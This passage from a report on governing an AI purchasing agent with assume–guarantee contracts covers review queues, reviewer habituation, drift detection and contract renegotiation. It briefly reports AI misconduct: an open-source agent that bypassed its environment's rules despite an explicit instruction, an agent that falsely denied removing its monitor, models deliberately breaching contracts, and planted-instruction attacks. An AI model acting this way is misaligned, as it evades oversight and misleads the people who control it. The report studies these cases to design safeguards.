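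Deferring keeps the order on hold past the deadline. This suits orders whose price and delivery date will still be good tomorrow, as long as the software repeats its checks before release. Passing the decision upward works only if it happens early. If the software alerts the head of purchasing after five minutes, and a review takes six minutes on average, the review has a 43 per cent chance of missing the ten-minute deadline, even if it starts at once.

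When an action is already under way, the software has to bring the agent to a safe state, and stopping isn't always enough. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and late answers contributed to congestion.

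A taxi that waits in the middle of an intersection does harm by waiting. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency services. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and park, a much better safe state. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then updated the cars to cross such intersections "more decisively".

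Purchasing has milder versions of this problem. Suppose the agent wants to cancel a €62,000 order, and the supplier starts production at noon. If no manager answers by then and the software denies the cancellation by default, the company has to buy the parts. The contract's default for each type of action should therefore depend on the consequences of wrongly allowing it and of blocking it. For cancellations before production starts, the company might let the agent act without approval if the cancellation fee is within a set limit.

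### Changing the trigger when reviewers are busy

The company could also send fewer orders to reviewers when the queue is long. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how to do this when the software's reliability changes too. Each case has a risk score s, and the software is in a state θ, which is either stable or drifting. An automatic decision has an expected cost of error c_auto(s, θ), which is higher in the drifting state for the same score. Sending the case to a person costs a fee c_h plus the delay it causes for later cases, written ΔV(q, θ) for a queue of q cases. The cheapest policy escalates a case if

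c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + ΔV(q, θ)

As the queue grows, ΔV rises, so only riskier cases go to a person. When the software becomes less reliable, the left side rises and more cases go to a person. The second result holds only if the added risk outweighs the added congestion, which Wang and Rachev have to assume.

The paper simulates content moderation with ten cases a minute and five reviewers. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a policy that responded only to the queue, and 26.05 with the full policy, which also tracked drift. Severe errors fell from 40.85 per cent to 4.65 and then 2.54. Responding to the queue accounted for almost all the reduction in cost, but tracking drift nearly halved the remaining severe errors. The fixed threshold was a weak baseline because it left the five reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review. The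 paper gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five people at 1.2 each can handle only 6.

Wang and Rachev also prove that no choice of threshold can make up for too few reviewers. If people must review some cases for safety, the average rate of those cases has to stay below what the reviewers can handle. Meeting that condition doesn't ensure that reviews finish on time. Suppose mandatory reviews arrive at 20 an hour for 90 per cent of the time, and at 60 an hour for the other 10 per cent, when the agent is behaving badly. The average is 24 an hour, which is within the capacity of three reviewers who can complete 30 an hour between them. But during a bad hour they will leave 30 cases unfinished, most of which will miss the 600-second deadline.

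The purchasing managers can't raise the €50,000 threshold on a busy afternoon, because the approval rule is mandatory. They could relax an optional trigger, for example by reviewing new suppliers only for orders above €1,000. The contract should state when to relax it, or tired reviewers will make up their own rules.

### Approval by habit

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right, however many cases they have seen. Evidence from coding agents gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic article. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do object when they are shown something they can judge.

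Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

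Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Even so, the testers' result is too low to dismiss. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A company that adds a reviewer behind an automatic check shouldn't assume the two will catch different mistakes.

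Habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, but hardly changed for Codex and Cursor, which had few repeat reviewers. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, the rate rose by about 9 points for each of the three agents with enough data. According to the paper, this is consistent with a change in the reviewers, but it could also mean that all three agents improved at about the same time.

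According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising differently, which could be reasonable for code they can undo but not for a payment.

The most direct remedy is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. It favours screening by risk, so that people see only the doubtful cases, but found no commercial product that did so. Anthropic's classifier comes close, but in an early test it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and Anthropic still recommends that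 people review high-stakes changes themselves. The purchasing company has an easier task, because exact checks on registration and bank details could clear many of the 134 new suppliers without human review.

When reviewers act out of habit, they review carelessly and quickly, which makes the queue figures look better. In the shadow stage, the purchasing managers missed the deadline for only 2 of 120 large orders. Under the queueing model, this means their reviews took about two and a half minutes or less on average. Response times alone can't show whether the orders were simple or nobody read them.

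The company can find out by planting two bad orders a day among the real ones. The managers should know about the test but not which orders are planted, and the software must stop any planted order they approve. If they catch all 40 in a month of 20 working days, the true miss rate is probably below about 7 per cent. The company should break the results down by time of day, since the coding testers did worst late in a session.

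### Reporting an incident outside the organisation

Developers must also report some incidents to a regulator. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose critical safety incidents, whereas California's law allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the duty applies to all developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), who report to the state's Department of Financial Services.

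The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developers to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain-language description.

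New York's 72-hour deadline leaves little time for a developer whose internal escalations are slow. If the 72 hours begin at 18:00 on a Friday, they end at 18:00 on Monday, so someone with the authority to file the report has to be reachable over the weekend. California's deadline allows another twelve days to investigate, but a developer subject to both laws should plan for New York's and file what it knows by then.

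The purchasing company isn't a frontier developer, and a wrongly approved €62,000 order is much less serious than a critical safety incident. But a payment to a sanctioned supplier or a leak of personal data may trigger reporting duties under other laws. The company's lawyers should list those duties and their deadlines in advance, and the software should alert the person responsible as soon as such a breach appears in the log, without waiting for a manager to decide how serious it is.

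## Recognising that a contract no longer fits

The managers' queue can fail even when the agent follows every rule and the managers work as fast as ever. Stricter checks won't help if conditions have changed since the company wrote the contract. To tell an outdated contract from an agent that breaks a sound one, the company needs a record of the assumptions behind the contract.

### Assumptions and guarantees

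An assume–guarantee contract has two parts. The assumption describes the environment, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do while the assumption holds. Meyer's courier has such a contract, since an overweight parcel ends the duty to deliver. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee, the agent keeps the contract if this statement is true:

A → G ("if A, then G")

The contract's conditional statement is true whenever its assumption, A, is false. Once the environment breaks that assumption, nothing the agent does can breach the contract, so the guarantee no longer determines what the agent should do.

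*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses this to assign blame when a system with several components fails. If the log shows that the environment broke a component's assumption, the component isn't to blame. If the assumption held and the component didn't deliver its guarantee, it is faulty.

For the same reason, assumptions are dangerous in hard constraints. If the ban on sanctioned suppliers assumed an up-to-date sanctions list, it would lapse when the list was out of date. A hard constraint should therefore have no assumptions, and the contract should state separately what the agent does when the data are missing.

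### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against assume–guarantee contracts. ContrAgent turns the assumption and the guarantee into separate automata, which are simple machines that read events one at a time and change state accordingly. For the rule "no refund before approval", the automaton starts in one state, moves to a second when the approval arrives, and enters a permanent failure state if a refund comes first.

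ContrAgent uses the two automata to give each contract one of three verdicts. A contract is IDLE if the environment has permanently broken the assumption, FAIL if the assumption stands but the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and ACTIVE otherwise.

The assumption may refer only to things the agent doesn't decide, such as tool results, user input and permissions. Otherwise, the agent could escape a rule by making its assumption false. For example, if the approval rule assumed at most 40 large orders a day, the agent could place a 41st.

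The final verdict can mislead a later reader because it hides the order of events. If the agent breaks the guarantee at ten o'clock and the environment breaks the assumption at eleven, a replay of the whole day ends in IDLE under ContrAgent's definition, which excuses the agent. The company should therefore keep the time of each verdict as well as the final verdict.

While the agent runs, ContrAgent blocks actions that would permanently break either part of the contract. It can also withhold incoming data that break an assumption. Withholding data helps against a forged approval, but if it hid a price rise from the purchasing agent, the higher price would still apply.

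Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on simulated customer service in seven fields, with 40 tasks in each. A written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
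| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18 per cent of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, prompting blocked 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent.

The contracts caught about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs in a set of recorded runs from 23 models. Correcting the most influential reading error in the log would have raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the misses came from rules that the contracts lacked. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes this as a gap between the written policy an agent receives and the policy the business requires. This gap can exist from the first day, before any conditions change.

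Two other tests also used recorded runs. In one, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks through planted instructions from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent across 22 models. In the other, it found 87 per cent of the unsafe records in a set of 571, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct.

In 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs on the fourth benchmark, Claude 3.7 wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policies forbid. Under the same policies, GPT-4.1 kept every checked rule in all four attempts at 88.6 per cent of the retail tasks. If another agent can keep the rule in the same conditions, the cause lies with the first agent. The first agent's log alone is therefore not enough to show that the rule no longer suits the work, although the rule may still be pointless.

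The results support ContrAgent as a way to catch breaches. They don't show how reliably it attributes a breach to the environment, because none of the four benchmarks scored broken assumptions separately.

### A price rise that breaks no rule

Suppose the company buys bearings from one manufacturer through 54 independent dealers. The agent places about one order a day with each, usually for €48,000. The dealers count as separate suppliers, so the daily limit per supplier doesn't apply. The manufacturer then raises its prices by 8 per cent, so the usual order costs €51,840.

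Large orders triple from 27 to 81 a day, though the agent is still buying the same bearings in the same quantities from the same dealers. At six minutes each, one manager can review only 80 in eight hours, so the queue grows until requests time out and the software denies routine orders.

Splitting the arrangement into its parts shows where the problem lies.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
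|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its checks | None | Hold every order of €50,000 or more | Kept |
| Purchasing manager | At most 40 requests a day | Rule within 600 seconds | Assumption broken |
| Purchasing as a whole | Prices at most 4 per cent above January's | Routine orders go out the same day | Assumption broken |

The company can't get the bearings it needs, although neither the agent nor the manager has failed. If the first two contracts together imply the third, then as long as the assumption about prices holds, purchasing can fail only when the agent or the manager is at fault. Since neither is, the company should check whether that assumption still holds.

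The software should read those prices from the dealers' lists, since the agent could quote them wrongly. It should also compare quantities, because large orders would have risen just as sharply if the agent had started ordering twice as many bearings at the old price. In that case, the agent would need investigating.

Missing information is another possible cause. *EnvOS* (Kadu and Gopal, 2026) points out that an apparent failure may come from the agent, from an update it never received, or from a grader that scored the run wrongly. If the new price list never reached the agent, it would keep ordering at €48,000. The check would pass every order, and the problem would first show up in invoices for €51,840.

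### Signals, and what they can be confused with

Few companies will have written down every assumption behind a contract, so they also need indirect signs that it no longer fits. Each sign has at least one innocent or unrelated explanation.

| Signal | What it can be confused with | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that no rule covers | An agent looking for a way around a refusal | See whether the actions follow refusals |
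| Recurring exceptions of one kind | Approval by habit, or pressure from one department | Check whether the stated reasons were true |
| Rising false reviews | A classifier that has changed | Rerun fixed cases with known answers |
| Growing distance from the reference distribution | An agent that has drifted | Compare dates with changes in prices, suppliers and seasons |
| Different results after a new model or tool | Ordinary variation between runs | Rerun the old set-up as a control |
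| A change in law | A law that doesn't apply yet | Record both the publication date and the application date |

False reviews are hard to interpret when a language model does the judging, because its supplier may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of cases that people have labelled. If the judge's scores on these cases change, the judge has changed. The purchasing company could check the classifier that searches emails for personal data in the same way.

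A new model calls for a different control. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of coding agents in which a typical 13 per cent of tasks flipped between pass and fail after the surrounding software changed. The same share flipped when the researchers reran the tests with no change. In a separate test with 100 items, each model solved cases that the other missed. An unchanged total can therefore hide losses, so the company should compare orders one by one.

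The company can directly test the contract's assumptions about tools. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies the written instructions that agents reuse, which go out of date when a web address, software version or login method changes. Only some of these details matter. An outdated version number in a comment is harmless, but one for a required software package can stop the agent from working.

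Probes that did not make this distinction had a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. Fan and colleagues' software first identified the details an instruction depends on, then checked only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a relevant change, and with the best model it found 76 per cent of known relevant changes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such instructions, notes that current systems largely lack this kind of advance checking. The purchasing company could start by checking the address of the sanctions database, the field that contains the order amount, and the version of the purchasing system.

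Legal changes come with dates, but the dates can mislead. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues record both the date a legal source became available and the date it applies. A company that knew only the first date might enforce a rule months early. It also has to keep checking the second date because that date can change, as it did with the late postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules.

### When the reference itself is out of date

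Bhardwaj's drift score relies on a reference that can go out of date. After the company opens a factory or changes suppliers, the score may stay high indefinitely even though the agent is working properly. Updating the reference continuously would prevent these false alarms, but it could also cause the monitor to miss real drift.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually shifted from safe tools to riskier ones that were still permitted. The agent broke no rule in 300 steps. A detector's score against a rolling reference reached 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the reference absorbed the new behaviour. The score against a frozen reference kept rising, but it didn't cross the alarm threshold until about 200 steps after the shift began and was still lower than the rolling score at the end, so the simulation doesn't establish that a frozen reference gives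 earlier warning.

It is better to keep the reference fixed until someone deliberately replaces it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lets users label alarms as right or wrong, and adds those examples to its reference set only after running the same evaluation on the old and new sets. The purchasing company should also keep the old reference, so that a series of small updates can't hide a large change.

A monitor may perform poorly even with an updated reference. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measured how well monitors separated failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When a different language model played the customer, the score of a monitor based on the text of the run fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent was the same and the reference came from the new runs. The test had only 21 successful runs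 before the change and 13 after it, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Sudden and gradual change

Researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the relationship between what software observes and the right answer. One of the oldest ways to detect change is a running total of small excesses, known as CUSUM. For the purchasing agent's large orders, which normally number 27 a day, it could be

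S = max(0, previous S + today's large orders − 30)

with an alarm when S exceeds 30. Subtracting 30 instead of 27 keeps ordinary variation from adding up. On the first day of the price rise, S jumps to 51 and sets off the alarm.

Suppose the daily number of large orders instead rises by one each week, to 28 in the first week, 29 in the second and so on. Ignoring random variation, S stays at zero for three weeks and passes 30 at the start of the seventh. A comparison with the previous four weeks would show an increase of only 2.5 orders a day, however long the growth continued.

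A jump in the curve therefore points to a single event, and a slow climb points to a trend. The last day on which S was zero shows roughly when the change began, and staff can compare that date with the dates of new price lists, software updates and laws.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 data streams and found that they generally did worse when the change was gradual. The results also depended on the prediction model whose errors the detector monitored. On one gradual stream, the same detector raised false alarms about 238,000 cases apart with one model and 1,400 apart with another.

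Iovine and colleagues count the first alarm within a set period after a change as a detection, later alarms in that period as repeats, and all others as false. A company needs similar definitions. Otherwise, if a price rise sets off an alarm every day for two weeks, the first will look like a detection and the rest like false alarms.

If the company tests 14 independent measures every day, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm on about half of all days (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51 per cent). Dividing the 5 per cent by 14 reduces this to about one day a month, but the tests then miss more small changes.

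Small samples make false alarms more common. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran daily checks for 30 days on data that hadn't changed. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days with samples of 50, on an average of 1.6 days with samples of 200, and on none with samples of 300. Another method raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced, so a detector with fewer false alarms isn't necessarily better. The purchasing agent's 1,000 daily orders are a large enough sample for such a test, but its handful of refusals is too small.

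An alarm also doesn't tell the company what to do. If more orders exceed €50,000 but managers refuse the same share as before, the rule still picks out the right orders and the company needs more reviewers. If managers approve every bearing order unchanged, the amount has stopped being a sign of risk for bearings, and the rule should change. (This only works if the managers read the orders, which the planted bad orders can test.)

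Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, built a monitor that separates these two cases. It has a third category for recent cases that overlap too little with the old ones to compare. In 40 simulated runs, it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified each type correctly. Common detectors that track only errors treated every alarm as a change in the rule. Retraining a model on 2,000 labelled cases because of that mistake produced a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

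Oda's monitor needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change, and it can recognise a changed rule only from cases with known answers. At 81 rulings a day, the purchasing company would need between one and four working weeks to collect that many cases, whereas it can read the dealers' price lists in a minute.

### What applies until the contract changes

The agent gains no new authority when an assumption behind the contract stops holding, so the €50,000 rule stays in force. Raising the threshold to €55,000 would allow the bearings order, but it would also exempt every other supplier's orders up to that amount. Such a change has to go through the amendment procedure.

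In the meantime, the agent can lose permission to order from the 54 dealers, and staff can place those orders by hand. At five minutes each, this takes four and a half hours a day. The managers' queue returns to 27 requests, and the agent continues with the other 946 orders.

Narrower authority suits cases where the agent's work is still useful but nobody can yet be sure the results are reliable. After a change of model, for example, the agent might prepare orders for staff to place. If the broken assumption affects every order, the agent should enter a safe state. For example, when the sanctions list is more than 24 hours old, the agent can still collect quotes but must not buy anything.

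A stop should match the problem in scope. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects all further actions. That is sensible for a machine that could injure someone, but in purchasing it would stop 946 good orders because of 54 expensive ones.

The company can't be sure from a drift score alone that anything is wrong, so *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses two thresholds. A score above the first puts the agent under human review, and a score more than 50 per cent above that threshold takes it offline until it passes a full validation. In the simulation, every healthy agent stayed below the first threshold and every drifting agent went above the second. No agent landed in between, so the result doesn't show whether the review stage works.

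The contract should list the interim measure for each assumption in advance, with the person who starts it and the date it ends. Otherwise, staff will have to invent one while orders are timing out.

### How automated vehicles leave their limits

Automated vehicles face the same problem at higher speed. The engineering standard SAE J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. A system that relies on a driver as backup must ask the driver to take over when it is about to leave that domain. A more highly automated vehicle must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition without a person, for instance by stopping on the hard shoulder.

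Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If a limit is known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

A purchasing company can copy that last rule. If the bearing manufacturer announces its price rise a month ahead, staff can take over the dealers' orders before the new prices apply. Staff can usually prepare the same way for new laws and planned software updates.

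The comparison has limits. A car can often sense that it is leaving its domain, because rain and road markings are visible, but the purchasing company may learn of a change only from a day's worth of orders. Stopping is also riskier for a car, as Waymo's taxis showed during the power cut. A car can resume when the rain stops, but bearing prices are unlikely to fall back, so staff will keep placing 54 orders a day by hand until somebody changes the contract.

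## Renegotiating the contract and putting the new version into force

Renegotiation changes the contract itself by an agreed procedure, whereas an exception covers a single order. The purchasing agent isn't a bargaining party in any ordinary sense, because it owns nothing and the company can switch it off. But the people affected by a change have conflicting interests, so the company has to settle who may propose changes and who may approve them before it reconsiders the €50,000 rule.

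### Who has a say

The head of purchasing owns the rule and answers for late deliveries, and the head of finance answers for bad payments. The purchasing managers review the held orders, the factory waits for bearings, and the dealers would welcome fewer checks.

In this company, the head of purchasing may propose a change, and the head of finance must approve it. If finance proposes the change, the managing director approves it. Managers and factory staff may also make proposals, and the company should consult them on other people's proposals, since they know how long a review takes and what a late bearing costs. The dealers can bargain over prices, but they have no say in how the company checks its own orders.

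A supplier becomes a party to the contract if both companies' software has to follow the same one, such as a contract on how a dealer confirms an order. Neither company can then amend it alone. Some people affected by a contract can't take part in renegotiating it. For example, an agent that screens job applicants affects people the employer will never meet, so the employer should name somebody to object on their behalf.

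### Agents that ask for wider limits

The agent handles more orders than anyone else, so it may be the first to run into a rule that no longer fits. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) proposes a framework in which an agent can request wider limits and explain why. A supervisor then approves, rejects or modifies the request. In their example, a customer-service agent asks for temporary permission to settle an unusual refund. If it handles similar cases well, its limits can grow to include them. Alternatively, the system may adjust the limits without human involvement, using control theory or machine learning.

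Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract forbids a learned component from changing the boundary of its own autonomy and requires an independent check even when confidence is high. Zabolotnii cites an incident with an open-source agent that could revise its own reusable skills without review. The agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it as a skill, which later revisions improved.

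The two proposals are compatible as long as a supervisor decides. No experiment compares them for automatic changes, and the CHANGE paper contains no experiments, so the choice rests on argument. Zabolotnii's position looks safer, because if a good record automatically widens an agent's limits, an agent whose mistakes nobody notices gains as much as one that makes none. A fixed formula is less worrying, because people can approve it and its range in advance.

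An agent can still draft amendments. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model refine the rules for an agent's tool calls, but instructs it to produce only small, auditable patches within a change budget. Rules that allow an action must be narrow exceptions, and the model may use evidence from attacks to restrict authority. These limits are in a prompt, so software should check that the draft follows them.

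*REPORT-OPS* (2026), a reporting system for supercomputers, separates drafting from authority more firmly. A critic proposes changes to seven kinds of policy, such as which sources to prefer, but cannot change the active policy or deploy a new one. A person approves or rejects each change without rewriting it. That restriction is useful in purchasing too, because an approver who rewrites a proposal becomes its author, and someone else then has to check it.

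According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex can already ask the user to grant a specific expansion of their scope. This suits a permission for the current task, but it would be a poor way to amend a company's contract, because whoever is using the agent would decide alone.

### What economists know about renegotiation

No contract covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely didn't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't think of every case, drafting costs money, or no outsider could verify whether a condition held. They may also leave a gap on purpose and plan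 to renegotiate once they know more.

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied a buyer and a seller who expect to revise their contract later and invest in their relationship before they know what the trade will be worth. The revised terms also divide the gains from those investments, so each side expects to lose part of its return and invests too little. Suppose a bearing dealer could spend €30,000 on equipment that saves €50,000 in serving the company. If a later renegotiation would split the saving equally, the dealer would keep only €25,000 and wouldn't buy the equipment.

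This problem applies to the dealer but hardly to the agent, which invests nothing of its own and needs no share of the gain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise don't expect machines to bargain over their goals as people bargain over terms, but they warn that a system that predicts a rewrite of its goals may withhold information to preserve the current ones. They raised this in 2018 as a concern for more advanced systems, but by 2026 OpenAI had reported an agent that falsely denied removing its monitor. The evidence for an amendment should therefore come from price lists, invoices and stock records that the agent doesn't write.

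### A protocol for machines that renegotiate

Computing services have had a format for renegotiation since about 2010. The original WS-Agreement standard allowed only one round. WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Negotiation* explains that the customer made an offer based on a template, which either led to an agreement or didn't. *WS-Agreement Version Negotiation 1.0*, an extension edited by Waeldrich (2010), lets both sides exchange offers and counter-offers to create a new agreement or change an existing one.

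In Waeldrich's example, a customer asks for 128 computers with 8 gigabytes of memory each. The provider can't supply that many and offers 96 of them, plus 32 with 6 gigabytes, at a lower price. If the customer later needs more or less capacity, it can reopen the agreement.

An offer can be advisory, solicited, accepted or rejected. An advisory offer still has gaps. When one party makes a solicited offer, it wants a yes or no, and the other party can mark its reply accepted or rejected. Even an accepted offer binds nobody until the parties create an agreement from it. When they create a renegotiated agreement, the state of the original agreement must change to "completed".

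Three of these ideas apply to agents. An agreed text isn't in force until somebody activates it, every offer expires, and the new version replaces the old one instead of running alongside it. The protocol also treats the parties as equals, which doesn't apply here because the purchasing agent's consent isn't needed. It leaves negotiating strategy and compensation to its users, so it doesn't help decide whether €55,000 is a sensible limit.

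### Language models as contractors

The dealers may soon have agents of their own, and the company's agent would then negotiate with another machine. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by having Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. None of the models added clauses for contingencies such as lost deliveries unless prompted to.

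The models then carried out prepared contracts over 11 simulated weeks with a software counterparty that complied as long as they did. They broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol was worst as a customer, typically withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, and 56 per cent of suppliers'. Easier contracts didn't make the models more reliable.

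This is partly because the models were instructed to maximise their own gain. When the prompt forbade them to be the first to break the contract, or described a continuing relationship, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. That is a large improvement, but such rates would still be too high for a commercial supplier.

The rules of the game also banned renegotiation and any communication after signing. One Claude supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. A human caterer would probably have phoned the customer and asked for a better price. Renegotiation might prevent this kind of breach, but it could make other breaches worse, because a customer could refuse to make the last payment without a discount. Sajja and colleagues leave the question to future work. Until it is answered, the company shouldn't let its agent agree to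 new terms with a dealer's agent based only on a promise.

### From proposal to new version

For its own contract, the company can use this procedure:

1. Somebody proposes exact new wording, names the assumption that failed and attaches the evidence. The proposal lapses if nobody rules on it within ten working days.
2. The rule's owner lists everything that depends on the old wording, including other rules, tests, tools, open purchases and the managers' workload.
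3. The approver, who must not be the proposer, sets the acceptance criteria and decides whether the change is narrow enough to test.
4. The software replays recorded orders under both versions and produces the decision diff, the list of cases that the two versions decide differently.
5. The approver and the owner read the diff and sign or reject the change.
6. The new version runs in a shadow stage while the old one stays in force.
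7. The company activates it at an announced time and keeps the old version ready.
8. The new version carries an expiry date, or at least a date for review.

For the second step, Liu and colleagues, in their work on agent calibration, mark each requirement as preserved, transformed, added or retired. Retiring an obligation requires authorisation, so leaving it out of a new draft does not remove it. They also fix the acceptance conditions before tuning a candidate, and log changes to the contract separately from improvements to the agent. Otherwise, if a higher threshold cut the number of reviews, the agent would appear to have become more reliable.

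Adopting an untested change can be worse than changing nothing. Liu and colleagues cite GUARD, a study that evaluated edits to the software around a fixed model on 236 test tasks in five fields. The original software scored 65.81 per cent. When the best-looking edit in each group was adopted unconditionally, the score fell to 56.11 per cent. With a gate that weighed gains against new losses, the score was 66.46 per cent, hardly better than the original, so the gate's main benefit was to keep bad edits out. Contract amendments may behave differently, but an amendment made to fix one failure can also cause others.

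*QuadSentinel* (2025) gives a small example of how easily this happens. A rule forbids an agent to delete critical system files, and the software wrongly treats a temporary log file as critical. A person therefore replaces the question "Is the file critical to system operation?" with a test of whether the file is outside the temporary folder and inside one of two named system folders. The paper presents this as a clarification, but the new wording doesn't cover a database stored outside those two folders, which was arguably critical under the old wording. Replaying a few hundred recorded deletions would reveal this gap only if one of them involved such a file, so the replay should include invented cases too.

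Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sort the diff into newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied cases. Readers should start with the newly allowed cases, because no person will look at those orders again.

### Loosening and tightening

Research on norms in multi-agent systems (groups of programs that act independently under common rules) offers a precise definition of both. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write Viol(N) for the set of all possible runs that break at least one rule in the set N. Replacing N with N′ is then

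- a relaxation if Viol(N′) is a proper subset of Viol(N)
- a strengthening if Viol(N) is a proper subset of Viol(N′)
- an alteration in every other case.

One of their examples is a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour on a 10-kilometre road, meant to ensure that no car spends more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys needs 40 minutes, so the rule defeats its own purpose. The authority can relax it by raising the limit to 20, by applying it only in heavy traffic, or by lifting it after the first half of the road.

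A revision that relaxes some rules and tightens others has to be classified by the behaviour it allows overall, not rule by rule. Nobody can list every possible run of the purchasing agent, but the decision diff samples the difference between the runs the old contract allows and those the new one allows. One newly allowed order proves that the change isn't a pure strengthening, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is, because the record may lack the relevant case.

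Dell'Anna and colleagues also discuss changing the penalty, for example cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 so that drivers speed more readily. This doesn't apply to a blocked order, which the agent can't place even if it accepts a penalty. The paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments and assumes that monitors never err.

Any amendment that newly allows something should meet the stricter standard of evidence. Mistakes from an overly loose rule are harder to notice, because the bad orders look like all the others, whereas someone whose order is stuck under an overly strict rule will complain the same day. They are also harder to undo, since a held order can usually go out an hour later but the company can't always recover a payment. People who are waiting for parts also ask for looser rules, and hardly anybody asks for stricter ones.

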